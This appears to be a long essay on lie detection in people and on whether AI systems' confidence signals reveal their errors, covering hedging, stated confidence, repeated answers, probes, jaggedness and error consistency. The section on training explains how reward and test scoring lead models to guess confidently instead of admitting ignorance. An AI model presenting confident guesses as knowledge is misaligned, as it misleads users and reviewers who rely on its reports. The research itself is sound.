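Levine proposed in his 2014 truth-default theory that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to consider deception, such as an obvious motive or a conflict with known facts. This default saves effort and is usually right because most statements are honest, but it leaves people open to the occasional liar. *The Source of the Truth Bias* reports four experiments on why people lean towards belief. The last suggests that people believe statements that seem internally consistent, which is a modest safeguard because a careful liar can tell a consistent story.

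Levine holds that honest people and liars have the same motives. Suppose two applicants want a job that requires fluent German, but only one speaks it. That applicant can get the job by telling the truth, while the other has a reason to lie. Other experiments by Levine and colleagues fit this account. Most people in them preferred honesty, but some lied when the truth would not get them what they wanted. The reviewer therefore learns most from a motive when they also know whether the truth would serve it.

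In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) tested how well people can detect lies when they know the speaker's incentives. Each of 32 students first watched a clock for 15 minutes, which most people find very boring. Another student then asked them to describe their favourite or least favourite high-school course and told them which opinion to express if they wanted to leave straight away. If they expressed the opposite opinion, they had to watch the clock for another 15 minutes. The 16 students who could leave early only by lying all lied, and the 16 who could leave early by telling the truth all told the truth.

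Bond and colleagues then showed different parts of the recordings to observers:

| What the observers saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Incentive, then description with sound | 99.1% |
| Incentive only | 97.3% |
| Description only, with sound | 58.4% |
| Description only, silent | 50.6% |
| Incentive, then silent description | 76.5% |

Observers who knew only the speaker's incentive, without seeing or hearing the speaker describe the course, were nearly always right. Those who then watched a silent video did about 21 percentage points worse, apparently because they let worthless behavioural cues override what they knew about the incentive. This drop did not occur when the video had sound.

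The near-perfect scores depend on an incentive that worked on every speaker. If only 70% of the speakers in each group had followed it, an observer who always judged by the incentive would have been right 70% of the time. Real incentives also have to compete with conscience and the fear of discovery, and observers may not know what they are. Bond and colleagues acknowledge these limits and give the example of a man on trial for murder, who has a strong reason to deny the crime whether he is guilty or innocent, so his motive doesn't help the jury. The experiments show that people can use motives well when they separate liars from honest speakers, but not how often motives do so outside the laboratory.

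### Evidence and questioning

When Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered actual lies, few mentioned the liar's behaviour. Most had learned the truth from other people, from physical evidence or from a confession. Bond and colleagues report that, in Blair and colleagues' laboratory research, observers who knew some background, such as what people normally do in the situation or what a preliminary investigation had found, judged more accurately than those who had only the speaker to judge by. But observers did not always use such information until the researchers pointed out what it meant.

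An interviewer can also expose a liar by withholding evidence at first. In an experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase and others touched the briefcase for an innocent reason. When interviewers began by saying they had found fingerprints on it, both groups gave plausible explanations. When interviewers instead asked whether the person had touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, the thieves often denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence.

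Ormerod and Dando compared questioning with observation more directly in a trial at international airports. They trained some security agents to look for suspicious behaviour and others to question passengers about what they said about themselves. Levine reports that the agents looking for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers who were lying, while those asking questions caught about two thirds. This kind of questioning tests what a person says against what they ought to know, so it does not depend on whether they seem nervous.

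### What changes when the author is an AI system

People's demeanour reveals few of their lies, so reviewers lose little when an AI system has no demeanour to observe. For example, a company that replaces a salesman's spoken claims with an AI-written brochure can no longer watch his face, but it would have caught few of his lies that way.

Losing motive as a sign of lying matters more than losing behaviour, partly because motive remains useful in judging written text. An editor can remove every hedge from a report without hiding who paid for it. If the 80 false statements a reviewer most needs to find are among the 200 that help a salesman earn his commission, the reviewer can check those 200 first and do as well as with the hesitant author in the worked example. An AI system earns no commission, and although training may give it something like goals, a reviewer usually cannot look these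 up as they could a salesman's pay. The company that runs the system may still have an interest in what it says, so a customer has reason to be wary when a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's own products.

The loss of these signs matters only where people would have lied or slanted their work. A translator seldom gains anything by mistranslating a manual, so knowing the translator's motives would not help a reviewer find errors, and an AI translation is no worse in this respect. Motive is much more useful for checking expense claims or a contractor's report on their own work.

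Some of the context that exposes lies remains when an AI system writes a report. A reviewer can compare an AI-written stock report with the delivery notes, just as they would a clerk's. With a clerk, the reviewer could also ask when the count took place, check the answer against the warehouse's entry log and talk to whoever else was on shift. An AI system that only summarised files was never in the warehouse, so the reviewer instead needs a record of which files it read and what it did with them.

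## Whether AI systems show doubt when they are wrong

A reader of an AI answer has no face or voice to go by, only the wording, any confidence level the model gives when asked, and several signals that require special access or repeated questions. If any of these signals separates wrong answers from right ones about as well as hesitation does in people, step 3 of the argument fails for confidence.

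### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the extent to which wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, and a system can have either property without the other.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to tell which 20 answers are wrong. System B assigns 95% to all 80 right answers and 85% to all 20 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who noticed the pattern could find every error by checking the answers at 85%.

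Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

System A's ECE is 0. System B's is 0.8 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.2 × |0.85 − 0| = 0.21, or 21 percentage points.

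The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and System B scores 1. The hesitant author in the worked example, who paused over 80% of the wrong items and 13% of the right ones, scores 0.83.

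Review depends mainly on discrimination. A reviewer with time to check 200 items can choose them from a ranking by confidence, even if all the confidence percentages are too high. Calibration matters more when someone has to decide whether an answer is safe to use unchecked.

### Hedging words

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* complains that AI tools may make fewer mistakes than before but still word them very confidently. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured confident wording in five open-weight models. Two raters labelled each answer by whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had none. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

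If the author in the worked example hedged at these rates, a reviewer who checked the hedged items first and then others at random would leave about 72 errors, compared with 82 when there is no cue and 28 with the hesitant author. The experiment's instructions called for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, so models might do somewhat better in ordinary use.

Sadi and colleagues also removed essential information from each question, so that one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of these cases. Either response is as clear a warning as a person's "I don't know". They guessed in the rest, and 52% of the guesses were wrong. But they hedged the wrong guesses about as often as they hedged wrong answers to complete questions.

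### Stated percentages

Any user can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models and found that their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. As with the doctors who diagnosed easy and hard cases, the models' confidence fell too little as tasks got harder. When they predicted a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chances of being right at 34.2% on average, but were right only 9.6% of the time. On easy questions, most of the models were underconfident.

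The differences between models are large. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured their Brier scores, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score about 0.19. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. One volunteer does not represent people in general, but the result shows that AI models can sometimes recognise their own ignorance. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models usually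 stated about 25% for these, and were if anything underconfident.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on a task closer to office work, answering questions from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers but got only 83% right, so its stated confidence was little help in finding the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more informative confidence ratings when the folder also held irrelevant documents. It stated less than 90% confidence for 37 of 118 answers, and those 37 included 14 of its 23 errors. A reviewer who checked only those 37 would have examined 31% of the answers and covered 61% of the errors. These counts are approximate because there were only 41 different questions and the automatic grader marked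 some correct answers wrong.

On other tasks, stated confidence is useless. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

A model's stated confidence seems to measure how firmly it will stick to an answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. In an experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Their confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC.

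### Token probabilities

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving every possible token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the probability of the letter the model chose as a measure of its confidence. In the four models that Kumaran tested without step-by-step reasoning, this measure had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.80, higher than that of stated confidence for the same answers.

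The probability a model assigns to its answer is a much less dependable guide to correctness in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The working has usually settled the answer by the time the model gives it, so a high probability shows that the answer follows from the working, which may itself be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In the smaller model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely to be right when it was on.

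Measuring a model's confidence over its reasoning as well as its answer doesn't necessarily reveal when it is wrong. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a popular method that averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain of reasoning by its lowest average. The score mostly measured the chain's length, because the lowest average in a longer chain tends to be lower by chance alone. Once the analysis controlled for length, the score carried no information about correctness.

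### Disagreement between repeated answers

Schneier and Sanders suggested asking a model the same question many times, which can work well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Any one of these dates looks like a fact, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing.

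Answers in sentences are harder to compare, because "He was born in Paris" and "Paris was his birthplace" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, then

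semantic entropy = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*.

It is 0 when all the answers agree. For three answers with three different meanings it is log 3, or about 1.10.

On problems with short, definite answers, agreement among a model's repeated answers is the strongest signal of correctness available without looking inside the model. Althoubi had open-weight models answer each problem eight times. In the models that could switch reasoning on or off, agreement had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other tests. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, does worse elsewhere, scoring only 0.60 on the benchmark used in *BEACON* (2026).

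Semantic entropy fails to detect errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Althoubi reports a study by Tan and colleagues in which it had an AUC of 0.88 for errors that varied between attempts, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that appeared in all 15 attempts. These repeated errors resemble false beliefs that a person states without hesitation, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

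Reasoning made the models wrong less often, but a larger share of the remaining errors were consistent, meaning that the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer when asked again. In Althoubi's larger model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem matched rose from 30% with reasoning off to 49% with it on. It rose in all ten comparisons of this kind. Agreement between answers was still a good sign of correctness overall, only slightly weaker than without reasoning.

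### Probes of internal activity

While a model writes, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to an error:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* is the set of weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

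*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labeled the names, dates and citations in long answers by having another model look them up on the web. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. A form of semantic entropy adapted to long answers reached 0.71. The probe also marks the suspicious name or date within a paragraph, so a reviewer knows where to look.

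Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found less value in internal signals. When they added these to everything they could extract from the outputs, the AUC rose by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. The two results are compatible because Obeso and colleagues compared a probe with rival signals one at a time, whereas Li and colleagues measured what internal signals add to all the output signals combined. Probes may extract, with little computation, information that the outputs already contain.

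### Length and hesitation in reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can resemble human hesitation, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that traces also tend to be longer for problems that take people longer, although the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30).

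Trace length has some value as a cue to error. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the test, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. Althoubi found that length was generally a better cue on open-ended mathematics, where its AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, than on multiple-choice tests, where it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80.

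Hesitant words add little information about whether an answer is wrong. Counting them gave an AUC of 0.81 for one of Althoubi's models, but this fell to 0.47 after correcting for length, because long traces contain more of every word. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found the point in each trace where the model's answer stopped changing, and "wait" and "but" were common both before and after it, so a "wait" is often not a sign of real doubt. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found a better predictor in the share of steps that the model tried and abandoned, but identifying those steps requires analyzing the whole trace.

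The scores below come from different models and questions, so they do not rank the signals exactly.

| Signal | AUC | Can an ordinary user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging in the answer | 0.56 (Sadi and colleagues) | Yes |
| Stated confidence | 0.51–0.77 (Kumaran) | On request |
| Token probability, without reasoning | 0.62–0.80 (Kumaran) | Rarely |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.81–0.96 (Althoubi) | Only by asking repeatedly |
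| Internal probe | 0.87–0.90 (Obeso and colleagues) | No |
| Length of reasoning trace | 0.52–0.97 (Althoubi) | In some products |

### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches users. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

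Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference small enough to be due to chance. People therefore rely on length even though it indicates little or nothing about whether an answer is correct. Length may even mislead people who know that longer reasoning traces tend to accompany wrong answers.

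Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if models' wording matched their internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two already matched, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the token probability was low. Participants' calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the questions did not, probably because most lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A reviewer who can look things up should benefit more.

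The models in these experiments are several generations old. But the low score for hedging in Sadi and colleagues' study suggests that in 2026 a model's default wording was still a poor guide to whether it was right.

### How people respond to visible uncertainty

Showing people an AI's uncertainty does not always lead them to check its answers better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

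Signs of uncertainty that users could see for themselves worked better in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, although Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

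Simple warnings work better in simple tasks. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, describes earlier experiments in which people supervised a program that sorted images. They performed better and decided faster when the program reported low confidence for its likely errors than when it reported high confidence for everything. In the paper's own experiment, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 images. A yellow border marked every error, but participants still had to recognise what was wrong and fix it. They corrected fewer errors when the misclassified animals were neither cats nor dogs, the two kinds the program knew, than when it had confused cats with dogs.

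### Why training can hide doubt

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, favours calibrated token probabilities. If the answer to a type of question is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, with nothing to show which case is which, a model predicts the text best by giving A a probability of 0.6.

In the second stage, post-training, the developer may reward right answers. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives each answer as often as it is right is rewarded in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers A is rewarded in 60%. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 1, although A is right only 60% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research by Xie and colleagues that fits this account, in which training on example texts tended towards calibrated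 confidence and training on rewards produced overconfidence. Human raters can add to the problem because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests encourage guessing.

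Tests could discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three, and abstaining scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance *p* of being right satisfied *p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.75. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would not change the overall incentive to guess.

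However, post-training does not have to weaken the signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model by rewarding justified confidence and penalising confident errors. Most of the model's errors then came with low confidence, and its accuracy did not fall. The models that did well in ConfidenceBench had also all been post-trained.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models match their confidence to their accuracy. On Michael and colleagues' questions about age at death, the expected calibration error averaged 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. But Althoubi cites other research in which reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. Newer models are not reliably better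 either, since the worst of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench was one of Google's most recent.

### Hidden, unfamiliar and misread cues

Some cues help predict AI errors, so step 3 is false in its strongest form. A company that asks an open-weight model each exam-style question eight times can get an AUC of 0.81 or more, about as good as the hesitant author's 0.83. It must pay for the extra answers, and it will still miss the errors that the model repeats.

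Step 3 is much closer to the truth for someone who reads a single finished answer, because the best signals are hidden from that reader and the visible ones are weak or easy to misread. Anyone can ask a model how confident it is, but interpreting the reply takes experience with that model. A stated confidence of 85% from Fable 5 was a reason to check the answer, while GPT-5.6-sol seldom went below 90% even when it was wrong. Similarly, people can't interpret an unfamiliar colleague's pauses until they know how that person normally speaks. With AI models, they may have to learn again whenever the developer releases a new version.

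## Where AI errors fall and where people expect them

People fail hard tasks more often than easy ones, so a reviewer can often guess where a person's mistakes will be even when the person's work shows no hesitation. A teacher marking algebra, for example, can skim the one-step equations and read the long proofs closely. The difficulty of an item remains a cue even if an editor deletes every hedge from the finished work.

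The cue carries over to AI systems only if they tend to fail at the tasks people find hard. Schneier and Sanders describe AI errors as seemingly random, which implies that they don't. A related idea is jaggedness, which means that a system's ability is uneven in ways that don't match what people find difficult. A jagged system fails tasks people find easy and passes ones they find hard, which matters most when a reviewer doesn't expect it.

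### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Someone who watches a student solve a differential equation expects the student to be able to add fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people reason about AI in the same way, which they call human projection. Their model comes from the theory of standardised tests. Each solver has a single ability, *θ*, and each task a single difficulty, *δ*. The probability of success rises with *θ* and falls with *δ*. The model also assumes that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

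Projection enters through the difficulty that people attribute to a task when an AI system attempts it:

perceived AI difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × actual AI difficulty

Here *λ*, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 10 for people and 60 for an AI system. Someone with a *λ* of 0.8 will estimate its difficulty for the AI at 20 and be surprised when the AI fails.

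Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each question wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. Yet participants' average prediction of its chance of success fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. That decline was about half as steep as the one in other participants' predictions about people.

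A reviewer who checked ChatGPT's answers to the fifth of questions that humans found hardest would therefore have examined about a fifth of its errors, no more than in a random check of the same size. How hard humans found a question didn't help predict ChatGPT's errors here, but it wasn't misleading either, because the errors weren't concentrated on the easy questions.

Participants also learned from single answers as the model predicts. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering one hard question correctly, saw how it did on another, and revised their estimate. For every 10 points of human difficulty, the estimate rose by an extra 1.6 percentage points after a success and fell by 0.8 points less after a failure.

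Experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics task to a person or an AI system, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI. Someone relying on projection would not expect this division to work best, because they would assume that a solver who is better at hard tasks must also be better at easy ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every task and 55% chose the best division. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% gave it every task and 73% chose the best division. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

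### Generalising from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimates. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimates. They generalised between subjects that seemed related, for instance from chemistry to metabolism, and were more likely to change their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

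Generalising in this way can make a better model more harmful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may give it all their mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong, whereas a user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic.

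To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict how people would revise their estimates, then compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, but worst for a cautious user who required 99% confidence. The reversal was slight, since scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and it depends on predicted rather than measured beliefs about models that are now old. It still shows how a model's usual accuracy can lead people to trust it on the questions it gets wrong.

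An AI's performance on one task may affect how much people rely on it for an unrelated one. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants had a good rule of thumb for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, participants delegated the easier crop to it less often, even though its predictions for that crop were the best possible. This could be because participants judged the AI's ability on a single scale, but that would not explain why they tended to delegate the harder crop more when the AI made errors on the easier one. Perhaps they saw the AI as a specialist whose strengths complemented their own.

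### How uneven current models are

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines can do well at reasoning tasks that people find hard, yet struggle with perception tasks that people find easy. In 2024 Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger language models still failed easy questions and avoided questions less often than smaller models did.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier", ran a 2023 field experiment on how AI affected management consultants' work. Gans (2026) reports in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that the consultants did much better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the losses to consultants' misjudging whether a task was within GPT-4's ability. The consultants were highly trained, so knowing the work well was not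 enough to predict where the AI would fail.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. For each task *i*, they calculate *zᵢ*, the number of standard deviations by which the model's score lies above or below the human average, and cap extreme values. The jaggedness index is the spread of these numbers around their mean, *z̄*, over *N* tasks:

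*J* = √[(1/*N*) × Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)²]

A model that beats people by the same margin at everything has an index of 0. In Morris and colleagues' worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in competition mathematics and −1.02 in visual puzzles, so its index was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which lowered the index to 0.91. Two tasks illustrate the calculation but are too few to establish a trend. The index also compares average scores, so it would miss a model that did equally well in every subject but failed the easiest questions in each.

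*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for elementary failures using 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The tasks came in families of four close variants. On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. People working without tools were right 90.8% of the time on the original task in each family. The best models therefore made fewer errors than an average person, even though the researchers chose the tasks because people find them easy.

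Task selection affects both figures. Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least three of four people solved it, which raises the human score, and only if at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed it. The results show that current models still make elementary errors, but not how often they make them in ordinary use.

Kelly and colleagues also counted how often a model succeeded on all 16 attempts at a task family, four for each variant. The five best models averaged 85.8%. If every attempt had the same independent 3% chance of failure, the figure would be about 61% (0.97¹⁶), so the errors must be concentrated in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, partly because 58% of the tasks included an image.

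Even strong models fail almost completely at some kinds of visual task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests 17 of them, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. This jaggedness is extreme but easy to guard against, because a user who knows about it can avoid relying on these models to count tangled loops.

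On other tests, difficulty for people is a good guide to where a model will fail. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, gave people and models 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to a single word. Three people tried each puzzle, and nobody solved 43 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% of all the puzzles but only 72.5% of those 43, so it failed 27.5% of the puzzles nobody solved and about 7% of the rest. A reviewer who checked only those 43 would have examined 22% of the answers, which contained 53% of the errors.

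Human difficulty predicts AI errors better on some tests than on others. When researchers try out exam questions on language models instead of students, the order of difficulty is sometimes similar, but *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the match varies widely between subjects and tests. A model can also miss a question that most people get right. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a question that GPT-4o often answered with "torch".

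### Error consistency

Two solvers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different items. To measure how far their errors coincide, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, introduced error consistency. They count two solvers as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong, then correct for the agreement that would arise by chance. If the solvers' accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂*, then

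expected agreement = *p₁p₂* + (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 0 when solvers' errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when the solvers are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 items right and a model gets 90 right. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If both are wrong on six items, then both are right on 76, so observed agreement is 0.82 and *κ* = (0.82 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.31. The table shows how *κ* changes with the number of shared errors.

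| Items both get wrong | Observed agreement | *κ* | Share of the model's errors found among the person's 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 0 | 20% |
| 6 | 82% | 0.31 | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.62 | 100% |

The last column shows what *κ* means for review. If a reviewer can predict which 20 items a person would get wrong and checks them, even a modest *κ* of 0.31 triples the number of model errors among those items, compared with a *κ* of 0. When accuracies differ, *κ* cannot reach 1. Its maximum here is 0.62, because the person makes at least ten errors that the model does not.

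Geirhos and colleagues compared people with convolutional neural networks, an older kind of image-recognition program. The *κ* between people and networks was close to 0 on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Agreement was higher among the networks than among people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for more recent vision models.

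*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 20 models and 153 people answered questions about pictures. The highest agreement between a model and the majority of people was a *κ* of about 0.4. When people saw the question first and could take their time, agreement between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63. Of the 518 questions that people answered correctly under those conditions, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models. Questions that were easy for people and hard for nearly every strong model were therefore rare in this collection, though individual models missed many others.

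People also differ from one another in which items they get wrong. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual shapes, *κ* between pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model and a person with a *κ* of 0.4 would not stand out among those pairs.

A low *κ* is hard to interpret when a model is very accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that *κ* with people necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. The most accurate model in Kang and colleagues' study was right 93.5% of the time, and the average participant 81%. At those accuracies, *κ* between the model and a person could not exceed 0.46, even if the model failed only on questions that the person also failed. *κ* may therefore fall because a model has stopped making errors that people still make,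 even if its remaining errors are no stranger than before.

All these values come from images. There is some evidence of shared errors in language, although it does not use *κ*. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate.

### Whether AI errors are random

"Random" could mean that a model fails on different items each time it tries. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call this kind of error variance and distinguish it from bias, which is systematic. Bias dominates in at least one task. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times on following tangled paths and reporting a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between runs (*κ*) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence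 in 42% to 74% of cases, although a great many wrong sequences were possible. Althoubi's finding that reasoning models often repeat their wrong answers is consistent with this.

AI errors fall unevenly across subjects and tasks, so they are not "random" in that sense. They are concentrated in certain families of elementary tasks, and the results for tangled loops and other visual tasks also show this unevenness.

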